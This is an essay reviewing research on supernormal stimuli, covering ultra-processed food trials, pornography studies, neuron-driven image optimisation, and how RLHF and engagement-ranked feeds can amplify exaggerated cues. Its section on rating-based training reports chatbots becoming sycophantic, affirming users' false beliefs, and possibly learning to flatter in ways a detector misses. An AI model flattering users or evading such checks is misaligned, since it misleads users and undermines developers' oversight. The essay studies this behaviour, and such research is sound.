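*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known feeding trial, in which ten men and ten women lived in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each participant spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. Staff served about twice as much food as participants needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The researchers matched the meals served on the two diets for calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre, and roughly for protein.

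People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. Almost all of the increase came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed the same. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, but in the second week people still ate 459 calories a day more than on the unprocessed diet. Participants also spent one day a week in a chamber that measured their energy use, where they ate from a separate menu. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 calories against 2,627), so the effect may depend on the particular meals or on the setting.

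### Later trials

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health*, tested people living at home. They recruited 55 overweight or obese staff at a London hospital, 50 of them women, and delivered all their food for two eight-week periods, one on an ultra-processed diet and one on a minimally processed diet. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating.

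People lost weight on both diets, 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The ultra-processed diet evidently did not make them overeat. Before the trial, they had been getting two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so this diet mostly replaced what they usually ate with healthier versions.

Participants rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour, yet their cravings fell more while they were eating it. Ten people dropped out during the minimally processed diet and none during the ultra-processed one. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, thinks commentators have neglected this difference. It could mean that people missed ultra-processed food, but participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for delivery and preparation, so some may have tired of the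 work.

In 2026, DiFeliceantonio and her student Zach Hutelin published a trial with 57 adults of healthy weight. They compared an ultra-processed meal with one that had nearly identical nutrients but was not ultra-processed. Dolan reports that the ultra-processed meal caused a larger rise in insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. Yet participants liked both types of food equally and bid similar amounts for them. Together with the 2018 study, this suggests that combining fat with carbohydrate may make people want a food more, but that processing itself does not.

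Few trials let people choose between ultra-processed and other food. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) is an exception. In this trial, 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet that was 81 per cent ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food. After each diet, they ate freely from a buffet that offered both kinds. The previous diet made no difference to how much they ate or how much of it was ultra-processed. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis of part of a small sample.

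### Why people ate more

Hall and colleagues found little evidence that taste explained the extra 508 calories. Participants rated each meal's pleasantness after the first bite, and the average ratings for the two diets differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. With only 20 people, the trial could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points, and a first bite may not show how appealing the rest of the meal is.

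The term "hyper-palatable" can be confusing because researchers usually define it by a food's ingredients. In an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group, Hall gave the examples of foods high in both fat and sugar, or in both fat and salt. A food can meet this definition even if nobody rates it as especially tasty.

Hall's second trial varied hyper-palatability separately from energy density, the number of calories in a gram of food. Participants ate four diets for a week each. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results for 18 of the planned 36 people:

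| Diet | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram, excluding drinks | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | (baseline) |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 55% | 1.01 | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 56% | 1.90 | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyper-palatable food | 74% | 1.95 | about 1,000 |

Participants ate about 630 more calories a day when the ultra-processed diet was more energy-dense. Adding more hyper-palatable food raised intake by about another 200, and intake differed by about 170 between the low-density ultra-processed diet and the minimally processed one, but both of these differences could have been due to chance. Participants rated the meals on all four diets about equally pleasant. In October 2025, Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analysing the data.

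Energy density also helps explain the first trial's result. Hall and colleagues matched the two diets' overall density, but only by dissolving fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Drinks do little to make people feel full, and without them the ultra-processed food had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than the food in the other diet.

Eating speed itself affects how much people eat. People in the first trial ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, and may have finished before they felt full. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 41 Dutch adults two diets for two weeks each, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One diet used foods with textures that made people eat slowly, and the other used foods with textures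 that made them eat quickly. The diets had the same energy density, and participants liked them equally.

People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the difference lasted for the full two weeks. The slow diet contained less fat, but the gap was still about 310 calories after adjusting for this. Speed can therefore change intake when density stays the same. Density also seems to affect intake independently of speed, since Hall's interim results showed large differences in intake between diets that people ate at similar speeds.

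Protein may have contributed too. In the 2019 trial, protein supplied 14 per cent of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6 per cent in the unprocessed diet. Someone who eats until they have had a fixed amount of protein would need about 11 per cent more calories on the ultra-processed diet. Hall and colleagues calculated that the difference in protein could explain at most about half of the extra intake.

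None of these trials tested the effect of price, because participants got their food free. Price could matter a great deal outside the ward. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 calories a day of ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals. Many Americans may choose ultra-processed food because it is cheap and quick, so the large amount Americans eat does not show that they prefer it.

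### Whether "supernormal" is the right word

Tinbergen counted how often chicks pecked at the red rod and did not need to know whether they enjoyed it. By the same standard, a food could be supernormal if people ate more of it without liking it more. Whether people ate more can depend on whether intake is measured in calories or by weight. In the 2019 trial, people consumed more calories on the ultra-processed diet, but a later analysis of the same data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, found that the unprocessed meals were 57 per cent larger by weight.

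These figures suggest that people partly adjusted to the density of their food. They ate 57 per cent more unprocessed than ultra-processed food by weight, but would have needed to eat roughly 85 per cent more to get equal calories from both diets. Measured by weight, then, their response to the ultra-processed food was weaker, but they still got more calories from it.

Dense, soft food may therefore work mainly by delaying or weakening the signal to stop eating. Forde and colleagues' participants reported nearly the same hunger and fullness on both diets, although their intake differed by 369 calories. This effect is still an evolutionary mismatch in Cofnas's sense, because fullness no longer limits intake as it once did, but it does not require an exaggerated cue.

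"Supernormal" fits the 2018 study better, since people in it would pay more for a combination of nutrients that is rare in nature. The term may also fit the 200 extra calories from hyper-palatable food in Hall's second trial, if that result holds in the full sample. The feeding trials cannot rule out a larger role for sugar, fat and salt, because the researchers matched the total amounts across diets. Hall and colleagues thought diets with more typical differences in these amounts might have produced a larger gap.

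### Milkshakes and dopamine

A popular argument holds that ultra-processed food is addictive because it releases a surge of dopamine, as some drugs do. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, tested this with the brain-scanning method used to study addictive drugs. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain displaces some of the tracer, so the scanner detects less binding.

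The researchers scanned 50 adults after an overnight fast and again half an hour after they began drinking a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. On average, binding in the striatum did not change. Individual responses varied widely and were not reliably related to body fat.

Stimulant drugs reduce binding by about 10 to 20 per cent, so the result counts against a response of that size, but a smaller one is harder to exclude. Nicotine is clearly addictive, yet it reduces binding by only about 5 per cent, and some studies have failed to detect even that. An earlier pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), did report a response to a milkshake. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results from much smaller samples may have been due to chance.

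They also split their participants by whether binding fell after the milkshake, as they had expected, or rose. Those whose binding fell rated the shake more pleasant (73 out of 100, against 48) and wanted more of it (56 against 26). But neither rating correlated significantly with the dopamine response across the whole group, so this is weak evidence that dopamine tracks either liking or wanting.

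The study tested the comparison with drugs. It could not show whether the milkshake was supernormal, because the researchers compared drinking it with having an empty stomach rather than with consuming a natural food.

### Measuring intake against need

Food has an advantage as a test case because scientists can measure how much energy a person needs. Hall and colleagues gave participants water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The researchers used the rates at which these left the body to work out how much carbon dioxide each person produced, and from that estimated how much energy each person used. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 417 more calories a day than they burned.

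Unlike the plaster egg, ultra-processed food supplies the energy that the response to it evolved to secure. The harm comes from consuming too much energy, and whether that happens depends on the diet and the person. Dicken and colleagues' participants started with excess weight and lost some of it even on ultra-processed food.

On the unprocessed diet, Hall and colleagues' figures implied that people ate slightly more calories than they burned, even though they were losing weight. The researchers suspected that they had overestimated how many calories the body absorbs from high-fibre food. They could spot the discrepancy because they had also measured body weight, which gave them an independent check.

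Social contact has no agreed daily requirement and no equivalent of body weight, so researchers mostly have to ask people how lonely they feel. This is similar to asking people how hungry they are. In Forde and colleagues' trial, reported hunger was almost the same on two diets that differed by 369 calories a day.

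## Pornography as a human precedent

Barrett counted pornography among her supernormal stimuli. It resembles AI companions more closely than processed food does, because it also engages responses that evolved for dealing with other people. Hilton, an American neurosurgeon, made the fullest case for her view in *Pornography addiction* (2013). He compared men who watch pornography to male silver-washed fritillaries, the butterflies that chose plain orange paper models over receptive females. He argued that surgically enlarged breasts exaggerate a cue much as the paper wings did, and that the internet supplies them in limitless variety.

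Variety matters because arousal fades when people see the same sexual stimulus repeatedly. In many species, a male that has lost sexual interest in one female regains it when a new one appears, which biologists call the Coolidge effect. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* (Sculley and Watkins, 2022) cites research showing that new erotic material has a similar effect on men's erections. An ancestral man would rarely have met a series of new and willing partners. A man online can see dozens in an evening, and software that generates sexual images could show him a new one on request. In the strongest form of the claim, the exaggerated cue is this supply of new partners more than the shape of any one body. Even if no single picture arouses a man more than a real woman would, the series might keep him aroused for longer than one partner could.

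Hilton then argued that such a powerful reward can lead to compulsive use. Much of his evidence concerns DeltaFosB, a protein that switches genes on. It builds up in part of the striatum when laboratory animals become addicted to drugs, and also when they overindulge in food or sex. When researchers artificially raised its level in rodents, the animals overindulged in food, wheel running or sex. Hilton concluded that drugs and sex change the brain through the same kind of learning, and that a man who searches for hours for the right clip resembles a compulsive poker player.

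He acknowledged that research on human sexual addiction lagged behind research on gambling and food addiction. The butterflies could choose between a model and a real female, but he cited no comparable experiment with people. To argue that images now outcompete real women, he quoted an essay by the writer Naomi Wolf. He also objected that critics demand impossible proof, since nobody has assigned children to smoke to establish that tobacco is addictive. That is a fair objection to demands for such a trial, but the case against tobacco rests on a large body of other human research, and no similar body of research existed for pornography in 2013.

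Sculley and Watkins tested the novelty claim, which a TEDx talk with more than 14 million views had popularized. In their first experiment, 123 heterosexual men rated photographs of five women's faces and bodies. The men then watched a one-minute slideshow of 15 pornographic actresses, who appeared clothed, nude or having intercourse, depending on the group. Afterwards, the men rated the original photographs again, along with photographs of five new women.

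The type of slideshow made no reliable difference to how much the men's ratings changed. If pornography increases the appetite for novelty, those who saw the explicit slides should have lost more interest in the familiar women. Heterosexual men did, as predicted, rate familiar women lower relative to new ones after explicit slides than after clothed ones. These findings give Hilton limited support, and because they concern photographs of strangers, they do not show that pornography makes men tire of a partner.

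### The critics' reply

Ley, Prause and Finn (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, rejected the addiction model. They described a typical addiction as a shift from taking a drug for pleasure to taking it out of craving, and found no study demonstrating this shift for pornography. Strong brain responses to sexual images prove little on their own, because people respond strongly to anything they enjoy. Students in Florida, for instance, show a larger brain response to pictures of their favourite team than to those of other sports. The protein DeltaFosB also plays a part in ordinary reward learning. The evidence in humans was mixed, since Hilton had cited a 2013 study linking DeltaFosB to cocaine addiction, while Ley and colleagues pointed to null results, such as one in alcoholics.

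Reid, Carpenter and Fong (2011) had already criticised an earlier article by Hilton and a colleague, which linked compulsive behaviour to shrinkage of brain tissue. In *Neuroscience research fails to support claims*, they pointed out that brains also shrink with age, so the same reasoning would make ageing an addiction.

Ley and colleagues also noted that the share of Americans who view pornography had stayed near 22 per cent since 1973, and that the largest change came with the video recorder, not the internet. They argued that if limitless novelty were as powerful as Hilton believed, the internet should have attracted many more viewers. This is a useful prediction, but a count of viewers does not measure how much each one watches. Sculley and Watkins, writing eight years later, say that consumption in developed countries has increased.

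Ley and colleagues thought that people who report a problem might instead have a high sex drive, a taste for intense experience, low mood or religious values that conflict with their behaviour. Both sides had financial interests in the dispute. Ley had written *The Myth of Sex Addiction* and disclosed royalties from its publisher. He and his co-authors contacted 20 American inpatient centres that treated sex or pornography addiction and found an average charge of $677 a day.

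Ley and colleagues mostly criticize Hilton for inferring addiction from a strong response. A stimulus can be supernormal without being addictive, as when a bird sits on an oversized egg, and a person can become compulsive about something no more intense than its natural counterpart. Even if they are right about addiction, pornography might still arouse people more than a partner does.

### Brain scans of men seeking treatment

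Evidence about wanting and liking began to appear a few months after that review. Voon, Mole and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity*, scanned 19 people with compulsive sexual behaviour and a comparison group. According to the review *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* (2026), the compulsive group reported more desire in response to explicit videos but no greater liking, and showed more activity in several brain regions involved in reward and motivation.

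In *Can pornography be addictive?* (2017), Gola, Wordecha and colleagues studied anticipation of a reward separately from the reward itself. They scanned 28 heterosexual men seeking treatment for pornography use and 24 who had no such problem. During the scan, a symbol signalled either an erotic picture or a sum of money, and the reward followed.

The men seeking treatment had a stronger response than the comparison group in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to symbols shown before erotic pictures, but not to symbols for money. The two groups' responses to the erotic pictures themselves did not differ. Men who responded more to the erotic symbols than to the money symbols also worked harder to see the pictures, watched more pornography each week and had more severe problems.

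Berridge's account predicts this pattern in addiction, where wanting increases but liking does not. The finding partly answers Ley and colleagues, but they had asked for evidence of a shift, and Gola and colleagues compared two groups at one time. Heavy viewing may have strengthened the men's anticipation, or men who already anticipate sexual rewards strongly may watch more and be more likely to end up in treatment. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to scan people before they became heavy users and follow them for years.

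The result also provides little evidence about whether the pictures are supernormal. The symbols had no evolved sexual meaning, and the men had to learn what they signaled. The pictures did contain evolved cues, but the men in treatment responded to them much as other men did. Neither group saw a real partner for comparison.

The wider imaging literature is small and inconsistent. *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors*, a 2018 review, found only seven relevant experiments and called strong conclusions premature. In one study of ordinary users, those who watched more pornography had a weaker response to sexual images in part of the striatum. Pornography may dull the response, or people with a weak response may seek more stimulation.

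Psychiatrists have since recognised compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but they have not settled whether it is an addiction. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases lists it as an impulse control disorder. *Alcohol and cannabis use severity in relation to compulsive sexual behavior* (2026) explains that the definition includes continuing the behaviour despite harm and despite getting little pleasure from it. The review *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior* (2025) interprets the findings of Voon and Gola as signs of heightened wanting, but *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* (2025) describes the classification as still controversial.

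Estimates of how many people are affected vary widely. Ley and colleagues used a survey of young adults in Dunedin, New Zealand, to estimate that about 0.58 per cent of American men and 0.43 per cent of American women might have a problem with sexual images. A survey in 42 countries produced estimates of 3.2 to 16.6 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers define a problem.

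### Moral disapproval and feeling addicted

Moral incongruence is the gap between a person's disapproval of pornography and their own use of it. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues found that people who disapprove of pornography more strongly are more likely to report being addicted to it. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* (2022) cite several studies with this result, as well as case reports suggesting that some people seek treatment for sexual behaviour that is ordinary or even infrequent.

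*The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships* describes a model by Grubbs and colleagues in which pornography use can lead to distress in two ways. Some people cannot control their use, and others suffer guilt because their use violates their values. A person may experience both.

*The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress* (Hotchkiss, 2021) studied 350 religious and 114 non-religious adults who had sought an online assessment for pornography addiction. The non-religious group spent more time watching pornography, but the religious group scored higher on a scale of sexual compulsivity. Guilt alone is unlikely to explain the religious group's answers, because those with compulsive scores watched more than those without. The study found no reliable difference of this kind among the non-religious, though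 with 114 people it could have missed one. Everyone in the sample already suspected they had a problem, so the results are a poor guide to pornography users in general.

Researchers testing the claim about supernormal stimuli therefore cannot use feelings of addiction to measure how strongly people respond to pornography. Two people may respond equally strongly but describe themselves differently because only one thinks it is wrong. The diagnostic criteria for compulsive sexual behaviour disorder allow for this by excluding distress that comes entirely from moral or religious disapproval.

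### The contrast effect

A contrast effect makes an ordinary thing seem worse after exposure to an exceptional one. According to *How attractive are your options*, Kenrick and Gutierres showed in 1980 that brief exposure to highly attractive people, such as media figures, lowered people's ratings of acquaintances of the opposite sex. Even a man who would always choose his partner over a picture might think less of her after seeing it, which could harm the relationship. Flattering chatbots might similarly make friends seem less satisfying.

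In 1989, Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg extended the idea to partners. As Lehmiller (2016) describes in *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships*, people in heterosexual relationships looked at either 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex or 16 pieces of abstract art, then rated their attraction to and love for their partner. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less of both, while women showed no such effect.

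The study included only 30 men. If half saw centrefolds and half saw art, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations for a direct comparison to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 60 men in each group, a difference of about 0.36 would be enough. If the true effect were 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, a study of 30 men could find a significant difference only when chance inflated the measured effect, so small studies that report significant effects tend to exaggerate them.

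In 2017, Rhonda Balzarini and three colleagues published three replications of the experiment, each with at least 120 men and 90 women. Kenrick advised them on the materials and procedure. They found no drop in men's or women's love for their partners or attraction to them.

In an interview for *Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners* (Dolan, 2017), Balzarini suggested that the original effect was very small or did not exist. She also mentioned differences in method, since her team worked online and Kenrick's had used a laboratory. Another possibility was that nude pictures had become so common since 1989 that a few more made no difference. If so, the people who looked at abstract art had already seen many nudes too, and the experiment could not detect a contrast effect that had built up over years. The experiment would still count against the idea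 that a single viewing lowers a man's opinion of his partner.

A newer experiment found the effect again in one subgroup. In *Shiver Me Timbers!*, McLean (2025) randomly assigned people in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, an action film about pirates or an animated one. The action film was meant to separate the effects of sexual content from those of excitement. *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) reports that heterosexual men found their partners less attractive and desirable after the pornographic film, while women and other groups did not.

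About two-thirds of the 144 participants were women, so only about 16 men, and fewer heterosexual men, can have watched each film. These groups are about as small as Kenrick's and have the same weakness. But the experiment raises the possibility that a long explicit film has an effect that still pictures lack. Testing that would take a replication with several hundred heterosexual men.

### Relationship satisfaction

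Studies of everyday use more often link pornography to dissatisfaction, at least in men. The meta-analysis *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (2017) combined 50 studies with more than 50,000 participants from ten countries. Men who used more pornography were less satisfied with their sex lives and relationships, but women who used more were not, according to *Study links porn use to lower sexual and relationship satisfaction* (Dolan, 2017).

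This link could arise because pornography makes men dissatisfied, because dissatisfied men turn to pornography, or because something else, such as a mismatch in sexual desire, causes both. Ley and colleagues cite a study of Dutch adolescents in which lower life satisfaction predicted greater pornography use later. Sculley and Watkins cite a study of a representative sample of American couples in which earlier pornography use predicted lower marital quality for men and higher for women. Following people over time makes it easier to establish which came first, but it does not rule out a shared cause.

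The difference between men and women still appears in recent summaries. *Are pornography use motivations related to behaviors toward the romantic partner?* (2025) calls the findings mixed but concludes that men who watch alone more often tend to report less commitment and emotional intimacy, while women who watch alone tend to report more intimacy. Many of the studies it reviews asked people to recall their behaviour over up to 20 months, and few could examine what happened on the day someone watched.

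A larger meta-analysis covers 21 observational studies and 138,192 adults. According to PsyPost's *Men who consume pornography report lower sexual satisfaction than female viewers* (2026), the meta-analysis's main comparison is between male and female users. Men might report lower sexual satisfaction than women for reasons unrelated to pornography, so this comparison cannot show that watching it made them less satisfied.

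Experiments in which people give up pornography are better evidence of causation. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes a small trial in which people gave up either pornography or their favourite food for three weeks. Those who gave up pornography reported more commitment to their partners afterwards. The food group controlled for the effort of giving something up, but the pornography group may have felt more committed simply because their sacrifice was obviously relevant to the relationship.

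### Pornography and the four-part test

Pornography contains cues that humans evolved to respond to. Bodies and signs of sexual availability mattered to reproduction long before cameras existed, and male monkeys are also motivated to look at pictures of female genitals. Novelty is plausibly another such cue, at least for men, though the experiment by Sculley and Watkins only partially supported this.

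The studies described here do not test whether pornography draws a response above the natural level. They compare explicit images with clothed women, abstract art, money or pirates, but never with a willing partner. A direct comparison would be difficult but possible. Researchers could ask couples to record their arousal and desire during sex with each other and while watching pornography, and vary how often the material changed. If novelty is the exaggerated cue, arousal should last longer as the supply of new performers increases, and eventually exceed what people report with their partners.

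There is little evidence that most users choose pornography over sex with a partner. According to research reviewed by Sculley and Watkins, people without a partner and people in unhappy marriages are more likely to watch it, which suggests that people often use it when they lack sex with a partner. Users also tend to report more sexual activity and more partners than non-users, and women who watch pornography mostly do so as part of sex with a partner. Americans have been having sex less often, but the decline has been greater among those who do not watch pornography. Pornography may still replace sex for some people, such as a man who regularly stays up with his computer after his partner has gone to bed.

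Watching pornography alone cannot provide a partner or a child, which sexual desire evolved to secure. A person who also has a sexual relationship may lose nothing as a result. The dispute is over how many people lose a relationship, or never look for one, because of pornography, and the evidence on satisfaction cannot settle it.

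## How training and feed ranking find exaggerated cues

Tinbergen's team made the red rod by hand and had to guess which features to exaggerate. Software can find exaggerated cues without anyone guessing, by repeating three steps. It produces several variants, such as replies, images or orderings of posts. It measures how people react to each one, for example by ratings, clicks or seconds spent watching. Then it keeps the highest-scoring variants or adjusts itself to produce more like them.

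The loop can work without anyone knowing what the cue is. It tends to settle near the level of the cue that gets the strongest response, whether that level is natural or exaggerated, unless the system can't produce a cue that extreme. The result also depends on which reaction the system measures. Viewing time is closer to wanting and a rating is closer to liking, so a loop that measures viewing time and one that measures ratings may end with different products even if they start with the same variants.

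### Selecting on a cue instead of a benefit

Suppose a chatbot's possible replies vary in warmth, which is the cue, and in how much they help the user, which is the benefit. Both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average reply, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A system generates a number of replies and keeps the warmest. On average, it gets:

| Replies generated | Warmth of the chosen reply | Benefit of the chosen reply |
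|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Each extra standard deviation of warmth brings only half a standard deviation of benefit on average. The user still gains from selecting for warmth, but a system that picked the most helpful of 100 replies would deliver a benefit of 2.51 standard deviations instead of 1.25.

If the system builds new replies from the winners, it can leave the range where the correlation held, and benefit can start to fall. Suppose the average benefit of a reply with warmth c is 0.5c − 0.1c². For replies close to average, this is almost the same relationship as before. Benefit peaks at 0.625 when warmth is 2.5, falls to zero at 5, and is negative above that. A developer who tested only mildly warm replies would see warmth and benefit rise together and might reasonably conclude that warmth was a good target.

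### Images steered by neurons

The closest physical demonstration of the loop is an experiment on monkeys. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. Their image generator, trained on more than a million photographs, turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, so they could alter the picture by changing the numbers.

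Each experiment began with 40 pictures made from random grey textures. A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and an electrode recorded how often the neuron fired. The software kept the ten lists of numbers that had produced the pictures with the strongest responses. It made 30 new lists by combining and randomly altering the old ones, favouring those with stronger responses, then showed the monkey the new set of pictures. This continued for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

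The team ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, and the evolved pictures became more effective in 45 of them. The strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures differed reliably in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those. One neuron had responded best to monkeys' heads and torsos in a set of 2,550 natural pictures. The picture evolved for it was a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots. Like the red rod, it had some features of the animal without looking much like it.

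The natural pictures were shown repeatedly in each experiment, so the neurons might have come to respond less to them, as Tinbergen's chicks did to the red patch. But average responses to these pictures changed by no more than 11 spikes per second in any monkey, whereas responses to the evolved pictures rose by 25 to 84, so fatigue is unlikely to explain most of the difference. A more important limit is that the response came from a single cell or a small group of cells. The monkeys could not choose what to look at, and a neuron's firing does not show whether an animal likes a picture or wants to see it again.

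Ponce and colleagues suggested that the evolved pictures might extend a neuron's preferences beyond anything the animal would normally see. To examine how far such preferences go, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, optimised a realistic picture for a neuron, then gradually altered it in many directions. When optimisation had raised firing strongly, 52 per cent of the alterations that affected the neuron produced a peak, with weaker responses on either side, and 12 per cent produced a steady slope. Slopes were more common than peaks when optimisation had been less successful. As in the peak shift example, a response may seem to keep rising only because the experimenter has not yet reached its peak.

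Results in people are weaker. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) built computer models of how eight people's brains had responded to photographs. They used the models to generate pictures that should strongly activate areas involved in seeing faces, bodies or words, and to pick the natural pictures that should activate those areas most from 72,000 candidates. They then scanned six new people.

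The generated pictures produced no stronger responses than the best natural ones in the brain's main face and body areas, and weaker responses in the main word area. They produced stronger responses in two secondary areas, and one of those results, in a face area near the front of the temporal lobe, was replicated in a second session. This test was harder than the monkey experiments because the generated pictures were compared with the best of a very large natural set, and because the software relied on predictions instead of each person's live responses. A brain scan also averages over a great many neurons, which may not all respond best to the same picture.

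In another study, *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ten people rated images from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant), and software used their ratings to choose and generate the next images. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps, but 0.60 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and an ordinary photograph of a puppy might well score higher.

### A simulation of agents and super-stimuli

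None of these experiments measured whether the optimised pictures were good for the viewer. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) explored that question with a computer simulation. A simple agent moves around a grid and has five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical survival, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. It attends to its most basic unmet need. Certain squares satisfy a particular need, and each has a salience (how strongly it attracts the agent) and a rate at which it satisfies the need.

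In the supportive version of the grid, the more attractive squares also satisfied needs faster. In the adversarial version, Lehman added "belonging" squares that were highly attractive but satisfied the need slowly. The agent chose these squares over the faster ones and had to stay on them longer. By then, more basic needs had often returned, so it rarely reached esteem or self-actualisation. The more slowly the added squares worked, the fewer needs the agent met on average.

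He then let an optimisation program redesign the belonging squares, starting from the supportive grid. When the program maximised engagement (the time the agent spent satisfying needs), engagement and wellbeing rose together at first. They later diverged as the program filled the grid with attractive squares that barely satisfied the agent. When it maximised wellbeing instead, the squares became both attractive and satisfying, and engagement rose as a by-product. In this model, an exaggerated cue does harm only if it comes with little of what the agent needs.

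The simulation illustrates the idea but is not evidence about people. Lehman programmed the agent to follow salience, so its preference for super-stimuli is an assumption rather than a finding. The agent also never learns when an attractive square turns out to be unrewarding, whereas a person who feels no less lonely after an evening online may try something else. Studies of real users are needed to show whether people do so often enough.

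### Why rating-based training rewards agreement

Companies train chatbots with a version of the loop called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new replies. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

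One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's views and conduct whether or not they deserve it. Agreement is plausibly an evolved cue, since somebody who takes your side is more likely to be an ally. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training can strengthen sycophancy. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

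Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 20 per cent of the time. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, the model will agree 40 per cent of the time when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 2 and 83 per cent when β is 3. The raters' preference is the same in each case, but stronger training gives it a much larger effect on the model's behaviour. A model that almost never agreed before training would change much less. From a starting rate of 0.1 per cent, a β of 3 raises agreement to only about 2 per cent.

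Average scores can be misleading when training is strong. Raters may prefer corrections on average, but if a few agreeing replies score extremely high, strong training can still push the model towards them.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. Several public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Rating-based training therefore does not always produce flattery, and in this test it favoured corrections more often.

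It is less clear why raters would reward false agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. Only the first explanation involves a social cue. To tell the two apart, Shapira and colleagues suggest comparing ratings by the person who wrote the question with ratings by somebody else. If shared mistakes are the main cause, the question writers should favour agreement more than the other raters. Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

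Developers can change what the loop rewards. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying this penalty requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief only by omission. A chatbot trained against a faulty detector might learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

None of this shows that chatbots agree with people more than their friends do, which they would have to for their agreement to be supernormal. Excessive agreement could still matter, for example by making someone more certain that they were right in a quarrel with a partner. Training on ratings could also reinforce other social cues, such as expressions of affection.

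### Feeds that rank by engagement

A social media feed usually selects from posts that people have already written. The platform predicts how a user will react to each post and ranks the posts by those predictions. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. Some psychologists argue that such systems exploit an evolved tendency to attend to prestigious people, one's own group, and moral or emotional information. This tendency was probably useful in a small community, where a quarrel between neighbours could affect everybody.

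*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

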